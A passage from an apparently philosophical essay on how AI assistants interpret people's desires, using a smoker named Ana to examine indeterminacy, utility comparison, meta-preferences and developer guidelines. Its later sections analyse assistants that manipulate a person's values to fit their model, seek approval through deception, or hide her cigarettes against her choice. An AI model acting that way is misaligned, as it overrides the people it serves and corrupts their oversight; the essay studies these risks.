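If the reversed reading is admissible, no action in the table has a positive score on all four readings. Adding more actions would not help, because any action that scores above 0 on the weak-willed reading scores below 0 on its reversal, and vice versa. A single reversed pair therefore rules out determinate benefits altogether. Only an action that scores exactly 0 on both readings avoids harming Ana on one of them, so an assistant that refused to risk harming her on any admissible reading would not put out the kitchen fire.

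Less perverse readings can also cause problems. In Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation* (2015), an interview on a philosophy blog, Williams considers the proposal that a person's mental states have whatever content makes her actions rational given her evidence. He notes that "wild and crazy" interpretations can meet this requirement as well as sensible ones do. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe one that he studied, the "bubble interpretation", on which a person is indifferent to events outside her immediate surroundings and thinks them very unlikely to happen. If Ana is at work when her kitchen catches fire, she doesn't care on this interpretation. Saving the kitchen scores 0, and it is no longer determinate that she wants the assistant to save it.

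So whether any AI is determinately aligned with Ana depends on constraints that exclude such readings. An interpretivist can appeal to constraints such as Lewis's principle of humanity, which rules out the reversed Ana because nobody with an ordinary life would reasonably want to lose her kitchen for its own sake.

Some rival interpretations cannot be separated in this way. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field gives the example of i and −i, the two square roots of −1, which are perfectly symmetrical. If a foreign community has a symbol for one of them, nothing in its mathematics could make i a better translation than −i. Field thinks there is no correct translation, rather than a correct one that people are unable to discover.

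Ana and her reversal look this symmetrical only to an observer who considers just her behaviour and the length of programs. The reversed Ana wants things that hardly anyone could understand wanting, and she is extraordinarily consistent in failing to get them. An interpretivist who treats these differences as irrelevant would have to accept that Ana determinately wants almost nothing. This is a good reason to think the differences are relevant, though it doesn't settle exactly which constraints to adopt.

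### Interpreting both sides

The AI's goals may be attributions as well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which applies theories of desire to artificial systems, notes that interpretivists and philosophers who identify desires with dispositions to behave agree that attributing a desire depends on how an agent is disposed to act. Software can meet this standard. For example, Park and colleagues built agents out of language models in 2023 that consider their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, and directing attention is one of the things desires do in people.

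But there can be rival interpretations of an AI too. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) gave the example of a thermostat. We could say that it wants its sensor, the whole room, or the whole world to be at the set temperature. If it breaks, we could say that it has changed its mind or that it would like someone to repair it. The commenter added that people are in the thermostat's position when a superintelligent AI tries to interpret them.

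We can compare Ana's promises with what she does in the evening, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* observes that when a language model only converses, there is no sharp line between its actions and its utterances. If the model asserts one thing and then contradicts itself, it isn't obvious what evidence should decide which of the two it believes. The same is true of what it wants, at least until it begins to act as an agent.

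Suppose there are two admissible interpretations of the assistant, one on which it wants Ana to be well and one on which it wants her to approve of it. With the three interpretations of Ana, this makes six pairs. If every pair is allowed, the assistant's goals determinately match Ana's only if they match on all six. This may be too strict, because someone comparing two agents would normally interpret both by the same standards, which excludes some pairs.

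Armstrong and Mindermann's results concern one agent at a time, but we can also use their definitions to work out what a shared scheme of interpretation preserves. Suppose a scheme assigns the reward function R to a person, Ana, and R′ to an AI, and both functions score the same outcomes. Ana's and the AI's goals match if R′ = cR for some positive number c, which allows for different units. If the interpreter reverses the signs of both functions, the goals still match, because −R′ = c(−R). If the interpreter reverses only Ana's, then R′ = −c(−R), and the AI that matched her now counts as her exact opponent.

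On the "wants nothing" scheme, both reward functions are zero. Since 0 = c × 0, they match no matter what either party does. The greedy scheme gives 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to anything else. Two reward functions of this kind are proportional only if they are identical, so the AI matches Ana only if it would do exactly what she does in every situation.

Here is how these schemes classify two robots, a helpful one that puts out Ana's kitchen fires and a hostile one that starts them.

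| Scheme of interpretation | Helpful robot | Hostile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible for both parties | Matches Ana | Opposes Ana |
| Signs reversed for both parties | Matches Ana | Opposes Ana |
| Signs reversed for Ana only | Opposes Ana | Matches Ana |
| Both parties want nothing | Matches Ana | Matches Ana |
| Both parties want only to do what they do | Matches only if it does whatever she does | Matches only if it does whatever she does |

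The result for double reversal is the most surprising. Even if there were no fact about whether Ana wants her kitchen saved or burned, there could be a fact about whether the helpful robot's goals match hers, as long as only shared schemes are admissible. Similarly, two rooms at the same temperature are equally warm in Fahrenheit and in Celsius, and only someone who mixes the scales would think they differ. The premises of the undermining argument leave out the possibility that a relation between two things can be determinate even when neither of them is.

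However, this kind of match doesn't help a robot decide what to do. Suppose a robot concludes from Ana's behaviour that she wants her kitchen to burn, and starts burning it. An engineer who interprets both of them in the ordinary way will say that the robot wants the kitchen to burn and Ana wants it saved, so their goals conflict. Their goals match only if he reverses the ordinary interpretation for Ana but not for the robot. The danger comes from mixing schemes of interpretation, which a system does when it interprets people under one scheme and plans under another.

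Interpreting both parties by the same scheme isn't enough either. Under the "wants nothing" scheme, Ana's goals match an arsonist's, because it treats both of them as wanting nothing. Under the greedy scheme, a helpful robot fails to match Ana because it doesn't smoke. Matching her then requires imitation, which is much more demanding than behavioural alignment and much less useful, since a person who hires an assistant wants some things done that she isn't doing herself.

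It is also unclear how far a sensible scheme for interpreting people extends to machines. An interpreter can use Lewis's principle of humanity to reach fairly clear conclusions about Ana, but nobody knows what it would be reasonable for an AI to want after a training run. The interpreter may have to relax or replace some constraints for the AI, and each change makes it less certain that she is still using the same scheme for both.

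### Strength of desire

Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether anyone can compare the strength of one person's desires with another's. Williams's discussion of this dispute is the closest philosophical treatment of what it would take for two sets of attributed goals to match. In his opening example, two friends plan to meet for a talk and some exercise. One prefers running and the other walking. If the walker's preference is very strong and the runner's is weak, then other things being equal they should walk. This reasoning requires a fact about whose preference is stronger.

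Williams begins with the simple theory that an interpretation of a person is correct if it makes their choices maximise expected utility. Suppose a correct interpretation of Ana gives her desire for a walk a strength of 5, and a correct interpretation of her sister gives the sister's desire for a walk a strength of 3. Adding 4 to all of the sister's utilities leaves her choices unchanged, so an interpretation that gives her desire a strength of 7 is also correct. The theory doesn't require an interpreter to coordinate the two women's scales, so on this theory there is no fact about which of them wants a walk more.

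Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, made a related point against the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that comparisons of different people's utilities were factual and could be supported with ordinary evidence. If one worker accepts lower wages than another for the same job, Harsanyi would explain this by saying that the first is physically more robust and so dislikes the work less. Davidson replied that we could rescale one worker's utilities and still predict and explain the same behaviour. The claim that one of them dislikes the work less therefore adds nothing to what we already know about the wages each would accept.

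Davidson nonetheless thought that comparisons have a basis. An interpreter can make sense of other people only by fitting their attitudes to some extent into her own scheme, including her own values. In effect, she applies one scheme to everybody, so in attributing a desire to someone, she has already compared that person's values with hers. On Davidson's view, this needn't make the comparison subjective, because we have no other idea of what desires are really like.

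*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) reports Ruth Weintraub's objection that Davidson's argument forces interpreters to put everyone on the same utility scale without showing how strong anyone's desires are. Mauro Rossi accepted that the argument fails as Davidson stated it, but argued in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a reformulated version still has some force against sceptics. According to Gandjour, Rossi's version depends on the belief that other people would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour objects that people are usually in different circumstances, and that Rossi's version then allows only comparisons of ratios, such as how much more someone wants one thing than another.

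Ana can reasonably assume that her sister resembles her. It is much less reasonable to assume this of an AI, which has no lungs, didn't grow up, and may never be in the same circumstances as Ana in any useful sense.

Williams's own theory does better, because it favours interpretations on which a person's desires are reasonable. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white bread, and it would be unreasonable for him to prefer it as strongly as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death. Facts like these can help determine how strong a person's desires are.

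But the theory still gets some comparisons wrong. Bob hates running and, to varying degrees, nearly everything else, while Bob* loves running and, to varying degrees, nearly everything else. Bob*'s utilities are all higher than Bob's by the same fixed amount. Given a choice between a run and an evening of television, both go running, Bob because he hates it less and Bob* because he loves it more. Williams stipulates that their lives are otherwise as similar as possible. They have seen the same things and have the same reasons to want things, so the theory gives them the same desires, even though Bob* plainly wants to run more than Bob does.

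Williams solves this by letting the interpreter take account of feelings. Bob's experiences are unpleasant and Bob*'s are pleasant, and Williams assumes that the range of possible pleasant and unpleasant feelings is the same for everyone. He then adds a norm requiring that, if a person has a pleasant or unpleasant feeling of a certain strength about something she believes to be the case, she has a matching desire for or against that thing for its own sake. An interpreter who makes Bob* as rational as possible must respect this norm, so she should attribute stronger desires to him than to Bob.

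The norm doesn't imply that feeling pleased about something is a reason to want it. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering violates the norm if he doesn't also want them to suffer, but he should fix this by ceasing to enjoy it. Williams also considers a woman who devotes much of her life to fighting climate change but gets angrier about queue-jumping than about climate change. He replies that feelings can differ in how agitated they are as well as in how pleasant, and that people's feelings are often out of proportion to what they care about. That is true, but it means an interpreter can't infer the strength of a desire from the strength of a feeling alone. Williams says it remains to be seen whether the account works for ordinary cases, in which people differ in many ways at once.

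Feelings could also help with the reversed Ana, although Williams doesn't discuss cases like hers. Ana is relieved when she learns that her kitchen is safe. On the reversed reading, she didn't want it to be safe, so her relief violates the norm, as do nearly all her other joys and disappointments. If the admissible interpretations are the most rational ones, the norm therefore counts heavily against the reversed reading. Behaviour and feelings alone would not exclude it, because someone could describe a creature that is always pleased when it doesn't get what it wants. Excluding it requires the norm, which is a normative assumption in the same sense as the others.

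An interpreter may not be able to use the same method on an AI. Nobody knows whether current AI systems feel anything, and if they do, their feelings may not fall in the same range as people's. So there may be no fact about whether an assistant wants Ana's kitchen saved more or less than she does.

For an assistant with one principal, this hardly matters. Bob and Bob* make the same choices, so an assistant that chose for Bob using Bob*'s utilities would choose as Bob would. It has to match the pattern of Bob's desires but not their overall level. Comparisons of strength become important when Ana and her sister share an assistant and want different things from it. They also matter when the assistant weighs one reading of Ana against another, since averaging the columns of the table requires a common unit, just as averaging two people's preferences does. Feelings may help less when comparing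 readings, because all three readings are interpretations of one woman with one set of feelings. Her feelings can count in favour of one reading over another, but two readings that fit them equally well might still differ on how much she wants to smoke.

### Sharing Ana's wants and serving them

An AI can want what Ana wants in two senses. It can share her particular wants, so that if she wants her lungs to be healthy, it wants them to be healthy too. Or it can aim at whatever Ana wants and try to find out what that is. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings of "wants what Ana wants".

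Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, counts an assistant as aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. An assistant that buys apples for someone because it thinks she likes them is still aligned if she really prefers oranges. He thought a definition that required the assistant's specific goal, such as buying apples, to match what she wants would be defensible, but would bring in many problems he considered less urgent and that would probably need quite different techniques.

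An AI can share Ana's wants only if a person or a training process first gives it those wants, and selecting them requires an interpretation of her. After that, the AI can work without interpreting her, which is a weakness if the interpretation was wrong or if she changes. For example, an assistant built to want her lungs healthy would keep hiding cigarettes from her even if she thought it over and decided to smoke.

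Anyone who copies Ana's wants into an AI must also decide how to handle the ones that refer to herself. *On my AI Fable* raises this problem for values that contain "self-referential pointers". Ana would say "I want my lungs to be healthy", but an AI that adopted those words as its own goal would have no lungs. The results could be worse if we interpret her as valuing deciding for herself, because an AI that copied this value word for word would want to decide things for itself. The copy has to refer to Ana wherever she would say "I". Even this is an interpretation of what she cares about, since she might want everyone to decide for themselves, not just herself.

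An AI that aims at whatever Ana wants has to interpret her every time it acts. But its aim can be determinate even when her wants, about cigarettes for example, are not. Similarly, there is a fact about what a driver is trying to do when he tries to park in the middle of a village, even if the village has no exact middle. The undermining argument therefore has much less force against Christiano's kind of alignment than against the kind that requires shared wants.

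Such an assistant would have to recognise when it has nothing left to discover. Christiano expected an aligned AI to decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by considering how important the choice was, how confident it was, and how annoying the question would be. He accepted that it might misjudge this too. These considerations assume that the person already has an answer. If she doesn't, the assistant could keep asking forever, or mistake an answer its question produced for one she had before.

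The claim that an AI is aiming at whatever Ana wants is also an attribution, and there are competing ones. Perhaps the AI is aiming at whatever Ana will approve of, which would lead to the same conduct until it found a way to win her approval by deceiving her. Her approval would then be like the thermostat's sensor reading, and what she wants would be like the temperature of the room. Another exchange in the discussion of Wentworth's essay concerned an AI that people ask to run a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. One side worried that in unfamiliar situations the AI's idea of what counts as accepting something would be very different from theirs. The other replied that a capable AI could correctly predict what people would say if asked whether a case counted. Both could be right, because an AI can predict how people use a word without using it that way in its own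 plans.

The same worry applies to the word "want", and interpretivism makes it harder to dismiss. Christiano allowed an aligned AI to make psychological errors, such as buying apples for someone who prefers oranges. Suppose an assistant adopts the reversed reading of Ana and tries to burn down her kitchen. If the constraints on interpretation are part of what it means to want something, as Lewis thought, then this assistant has a different goal, which it may also call "what Ana wants", rather than a mistaken belief about what she wants. It was therefore never aligned with her in Christiano's sense. The constraints help to determine which assistants are mistaken about Ana and which have a different goal. An assistant that hides her cigarettes because it considers every craving a weakness falls somewhere between the two.

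## Choosing how people are to be interpreted

Whoever builds Ana's assistant has to decide how it will interpret her, because that choice alone may determine whether it hides her cigarettes or orders them. Researchers seldom present this as a decision. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Smart and colleagues decided to check for definitions only after a first pass through the papers.

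### A teapot and a football match

In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong contrasts two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has looked closely enough to be certain, but either there is one or there isn't. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. The referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand, and Argentina went through. Argentina won if winning means getting the official result, but arguably didn't if it means winning within the rules. More evidence would not settle the second question, because we already know everything relevant.

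Researchers often write as if values were like the teapot. They suppose that a person has a true reward function R and offer a procedure P for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they are really using P to define the person's values, much as a football association decides what counts as winning. When P gives an odd answer, someone who thinks of it as an estimate will try to make it more accurate, while someone who thinks of it as a definition will ask whether it suits the purpose. For example, if we define victory by the official result, we might ask whether we mind that a referee could conceal a foul. If we define Ana's wants by what she says in the morning, we might ask whether we mind that her sister is often in the room.

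Armstrong gives the same advice to people who believe in a true R, because he thinks it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something nobody has defined. That goes too far, since people improved thermometers for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory definition of temperature, largely by checking thermometers against one another. There is also a position between the teapot and the football match. If the ordinary meaning of "want" constrains interpretation, as Lewis thought, a procedure that concludes that Ana wants her kitchen to burn is mistaken. But ordinary meaning may not settle whether she wants tonight's cigarettes, and in that case Armstrong's question seems the right one to ask.

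### Comparing interpretations with one another

Steiner, who thinks people have no True Values, proposes something like the thermometer makers' method. His version of Goodhart's law compares models of a person's values only with one another. He sees a practical advantage in this, because an AI can inspect and compare all of its own models, while nobody can inspect True Values.

To choose among the models, Steiner relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how others should interpret them. When he says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, such as dancing or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. An AI that modeled him only in terms of sensations might keep him at home eating sugar, which he is sure he wouldn't want. The most detailed model would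 be no better, since it might imply that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wants to obey the laws of physics. So the AI has to know how he wants it to model him before it can compare even two plans.

Ana also has preferences about how the assistant should interpret her. For example, she might tell it at breakfast to ignore whatever she asks for after nine.

Meta-preferences also cover how to settle conflicts. Steiner imagines an AI that resolves every evenly balanced moral question by picking the answer that leads to the most paperclips. Each decision is hard to fault, but the pattern is clearly bad. Similarly, when Ana has no preference between two brands of coffee, her assistant might always pick the one that pays a commission. She may well have a preference about how the assistant breaks such ties.

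### Staying where the models agree

Steiner's proposal also includes a rule of caution. A model of someone's preferences works only in a certain range of situations, just as Newtonian mechanics works only for things that move much more slowly than light. An AI can tell that it is leaving that range when its models of the person begin to give conflicting results.

Suppose an assistant has ten models of Ana's taste in food. Nine score a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth scores it 1,000. All ten score her usual supper 7. The strange meal averages (9 × 2 + 1,000) ÷ 10 = 101.8, so an assistant that averages the scores will serve it. An assistant that compares the lowest scores, 2 and 7, will serve the usual supper. Steiner favours rules that give more weight to the pessimistic models or penalise disagreement among the models.

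He thinks this caution makes sense only if there is no true model. If one model were true and the AI didn't know which, he says, it should weight each by its probability and take the average. But someone who believes in a true model can also distrust a score of 1,000 out of 10. A model whose score is so far from those of nine others is probably broken, and the highest of many unreliable estimates tends to be an overestimate. Steiner and the believer disagree only after both have corrected for these errors. Steiner can then still give the optimistic model less weight because Ana would want him to.

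Too much caution leads to inaction. Micah Carroll and colleagues considered a rule under which an AI may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always passes this test, and that in real situations perhaps little else does.

One of Steiner's readers raised a different problem. Sometimes every option lies outside the familiar range, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AIs to invent new technologies. Steiner had said he would trust a good AI to examine very strange situations and then avoid them. That policy is sensible when the AI can avoid them, but some new situations are unavoidable. Ana, for example, has never had an assistant that could lock a cupboard. On the first evening that it can, even leaving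 the cupboard open is a new kind of decision.

### The circle

The obvious objection to using meta-preferences to help choose an interpretation is that they are preferences too, so an AI needs an interpretation to infer them from what people say and do. Suppose Ana tells her assistant at breakfast to ignore what she asks for after nine. After nine, she tells it to ignore what she said at breakfast, because she was only trying to please her sister. The assistant can't tell which instruction reflects her considered view without already interpreting her.

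In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner calls the standard "self-referential" and considers this acceptable. He thinks people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way even if they have no deep justification for it.

Whether the circularity does any harm depends on whether different starting weights lead to different results. Suppose the assistant gives a weight of w to what Ana says in the morning and 1 − w to what she says in the evening. It then uses those weights to work out what weight she would want mornings to have, and takes the answer as its new w. Suppose the answer is always 0.3 + 0.5w. An assistant that starts at 0 moves to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. One that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65. Both approach 0.6, so the starting weight doesn't affect the eventual result.

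Now suppose that Ana wants only mornings to count when it is morning and only evenings to count when it is evening, and that the assistant sides with whichever has more weight. The weight on mornings ends at 1 if it starts above 0.5 and at 0 if it starts below 0.5. Consulting her again doesn't change the result, because the assistant sides with the same preference that produced it.

The degenerate readings also support themselves, in that an assistant that began with either one would have no reason to abandon it. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to treat her as someone who cares about her lungs. On the reversed reading, she always acts against her own wants, so her request is evidence that she wants the assistant to treat her as someone who hates her lungs. If she is instead read as wanting nothing, she has no meta-preferences that could correct the reading.

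Steiner grants that an AI's conclusions depend on its starting point. Even the decision to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution depends on a starting assumption. His proposal therefore can't replace assumptions such as Lewis's principle of humanity. It can refine an interpretation that is already roughly sensible, but people who share a sensible starting point may still reach different conclusions.

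### Whether the result must be a utility function

Steiner credits Armstrong with several of the ideas behind his proposal, including that human preferences are underdefined and that we can simply pick a way of completing them that seems good to us. They differ over what the result should look like. According to one of Steiner's readers, Armstrong thinks it has to be a utility function, because a system that maximises one is in reflective equilibrium, meaning roughly that it has no reason by its own standards to change how it chooses. Steiner describes the difference as partly one of emphasis. He says Armstrong is keener to build imperfect models of people with existing tools, while he is more interested in new methods that could learn the whole structure of those models.

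In *The AI is the model*, Steiner explains why he avoids a separate utility function. He once hoped to extract people's values as a simple object that any planning program could use. But an AI can represent his desire to go to the gym only if it has a model of him that includes his idea of a gym, because he doesn't want a particular arrangement of atoms. People also care about duration and change, so a utility function would have to score whole histories of the world. If Ana cares about the order in which she smokes and refrains over thirty evenings, there are 2³⁰ sequences to score, more than a billion. A shorter description would use ideas such as "cutting down" and "relapse", and the planner would have to keep consulting the model of Ana to apply them. What the AI learns about how she wants to be interpreted might also change how it reasons. Steiner concludes that we shouldn't expect to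 find human values in one separable part of a well-designed AI.

This argument shows that a utility function would be unwieldy, but a system could still behave as if it had one. Indeterminacy gives a better argument against utility functions. Suppose the assistant prefers one action to another only if all three readings of Ana agree. On the scores used earlier, it prefers asking her about her cravings to doing nothing. It has no preference between hiding her cigarettes and either of these, because the readings disagree. If having no preference meant giving two actions equal scores, hiding would score the same as both asking and doing nothing, so those two would score the same as each other. But the assistant prefers asking, so no utility function describes its preferences.

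An assistant like this may not be irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally. If they are right, the reason the reader attributed to Armstrong is much weaker.

### Changing Ana to fit

An AI can change the person it is interpreting to fit its interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse this danger in an appendix, using a model in which an assistant makes a single choice at the start. It can leave a person alone, or it can choose any reward function and turn her into someone who pursues it perfectly. The methods they have in mind range from propaganda to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

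Suppose the assistant turns Ana into someone whose main aim is to line up her teaspoons every night. Three accounts fit her behaviour. On the first, she is rational, and her values always included caring about teaspoons after such a change. On the second, the assistant destroyed her rationality but happened to leave her doing exactly what she values. On the third, her values haven't changed, and the assistant is forcing her to act against them. The assistant has harmed her only on the third account. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy has high regret according to that function. So we need an interpretation of Ana before we can tell whether the assistant has overridden her reward function.

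Their model also shows why an assistant that means well might do this. Suppose the best life open to Ana scores 40 points out of 100 by her ordinary values, since health and love are hard to come by, and that she is rational enough to get all 40. Lining up teaspoons is easy and would score the full 100 if she valued only that. The assistant is 99 per cent sure that her ordinary values would remain her real ones after the change. If the altered life is worth x by those values, the assistant expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99x from changing her, which is more than 40 whenever x is more than about 39.4. If she lives as before except for spending two minutes a night lining up teaspoons, x might well be 39.9, so the assistant would change her.

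When a person is not fully rational, the assistant can gain by changing her even if it has no doubt about her values. Suppose Ana's own choices earn her only 30 of the 40 points. An assistant that knew her values perfectly could gain 10 by turning her into someone who pursues them without error. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving an irrational human should not obey her blindly. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, because such a robot would take control away from her.

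This conclusion depends on a simplification in the model: Ana's ordinary values score the same events equally whether or not the assistant has interfered with her mind, so she doesn't object to the interference itself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that they have not yet captured mental integrity or self-determination. If Ana values deciding for herself, and losing that would lower her score by more than 10 points, the assistant should leave her alone. But then her protection depends on the assistant interpreting her correctly, and her behaviour doesn't determine which interpretation is correct.

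Suppose the assistant starts with the reading that Ana values cigarettes, and tells her each evening that she has earned one. After a year, she no longer says she will stop smoking. The reading now fits her better than it did at the start, partly because the assistant acted on it. An interpretivist can still deny that it was correct all along, because the best interpretation of Ana's whole life may be that she wanted to stop and the assistant talked her out of it. But an assistant that checks only how well its model fits her current behaviour will count the year as a success.

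### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think this kind of influence is natural and unavoidable, because anything that structures people's choices affects what they come to want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed, although expressing an emotion is not the same as wanting something. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time along with the rest of the world, partly in response to what the AI does and how it presents information. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers choose them rather than learning them from each user.

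Here is how an assistant would fare if it persuaded Ana, using only true statements, to become a contented smoker.

| Constraint | What it requires | The persuasive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her urges, goals and deeper values don't conflict too much | Passes, because she no longer wishes to stop |
| Reflective endorsement | She approves of how things went, judged by her preferences at the end | Passes, because she is content |
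| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline | Fails, if the baseline is Ana left alone and the change is large |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | It keeps her options open while her wants are unclear | Probably fails, because a settled habit is harder to give up |

Reflective endorsement helps least here, because the assistant has already changed the person who judges the outcome. Most of the protection has to come from bounded influence. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Ana cares about her health, and it would stay at 0.5 without the assistant. Suppose also that the gap between her actual number and 0.5 can never exceed 0.1, and that the daily gaps can't add up to more than 5. The assistant could then move her to 0.4 on the first day and keep her there for 50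 days without breaking either limit. Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control how fast she changes, but as written it controls only how far, so it allows an overnight shift.

The baseline is the harder problem. Kanwal and Tran say it depends on the context, and for education they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. They admit that "no intervention" is a poor baseline when a person's existing path already reflects some harm, as in addiction. For Ana, the designers have to choose among the smoker she is, the person she would be without nicotine, and perhaps the person she would become with a good counsellor. That choice is very close to choosing among the three readings of her. This fits Kanwal and Tran's view that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in a person count as improvements.

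### Norms for assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role rather than satisfy preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. They think much current practice already works like this. When developers pay people to compare a model's answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The judges can pick the better answer by these criteria without wanting it for themselves.

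A good assistant, on their account, doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone prefers. It recognises that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make her own informed decision. It also lets her values change without manipulating them. This is useful when several readings of Ana are equally good, because instead of picking one, the assistant can tell her that cigarettes are on the list and ask whether she wants them.

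But the assistant still has to interpret Ana. It must work out that this choice is hard for her while the choice of washing powder isn't, which of her requests come from her values, and what would count as manipulating her rather than informing her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such systems have to learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as a separate task from learning how to assist. They think a single score is good enough for activities like buying groceries, where people can usually weigh their values against one another, and this is true of nearly everything on Ana's shopping list.

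The standards need interpreting as well. Developers would learn them from people's judgements about good assistance, and those people may disagree or make mistakes. A judge who approves of hiding Ana's cigarettes might think that good assistants protect people from temptation, or might dislike smoke. Still, errors about an assistant's role are easier to correct than errors about Ana, because many people can discuss what an assistant should do without knowing anything about her.

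### Thick values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to using preferences to represent values because a ranking of options looks the same whether it reflects a value or an addiction. Some economists try to purify preferences by asking what people would choose with full information, or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. The paper replies that someone then has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions to exclude, and that the preferences can't be used to decide this.

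They propose instead "thick models of value," which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. In one example, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" aren't values by this definition. The interviews are meant to identify what people think the chatbot should pay attention to, such as whether its reply is kind or supportive.

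An interviewer of this sort might learn that Ana values the ten minutes on the balcony when nobody needs anything from her, and that the evening cigarette is her excuse for them. The assistant could then help protect the ten minutes. Asking what she values about the evening is more useful than asking whether she ranks smoking above not smoking, and no ranking would have prompted that question.

It is also plainly an interpretation, because a model that excludes addictions from the start already rules out the reading on which Ana simply values cigarettes. Edelman and colleagues want to separate addictions and passing fads from what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", a standard close to Lewis's principle of humanity. Their argument against purified preferences also applies to their own proposal, since someone has to decide which values are legitimate. They could answer that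 they make this decision openly, so others can dispute it. That is an advantage, although they acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that sell AI assistants can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions, so they write down in ordinary language how their models should interpret requests. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and give Anthropic's constitutional method and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. They criticize such texts for not committing to any view of what values are or how they fit together. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't specify whether the model should supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

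The companies' documents are more specific than this example suggests. To be helpful under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should identify what a person is immediately asking for, without taking the request too literally or reading too much into it. It should also consider the goal behind the request and any unstated standards that a good answer would meet. And it should respect the person's own choices and care about her deeper interests. If Ana asks for cigarettes, these rules favour ordering them, perhaps with a mention of what she said at breakfast, but they don't specify how many such mentions would be too many.

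Anthropic also tells Claude how to interpret the businesses that deploy it. An airline might instruct its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. Out of context, this looks odd and might even seem to keep useful information from passengers. Claude should reason as a new employee would, and suppose that the airline doesn't want to appear to be predicting delays. In general, it should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. This is very like Lewis's charity, except that Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could do.

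The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models to consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. They also tell models not to pursue goals beyond those that their instructions and the Spec support. An assistant that follows this rule has less licence to pursue Ana's health as a goal of its own.

These rules are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. No record of Ana's behaviour, however long, could show how literally an assistant should take her or how much her wellbeing should count against her stated wishes. People at the companies decided both questions. Their assumptions are at least easier to inspect than those in a formula for noisy rationality, and Ana could read them and object.

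But the rules leave much of the interpretation to the model that applies them. To judge which goal plausibly lies behind a request, a model needs some view of how people's goals lead to their actions. Two models following the same published rule could therefore interpret Ana's nightly orders differently. One that overestimates people's rationality, as language models did in the experiment with gambles, might take the orders as good evidence of her deeper goals, while the other might treat them as a habit she is trying to break.
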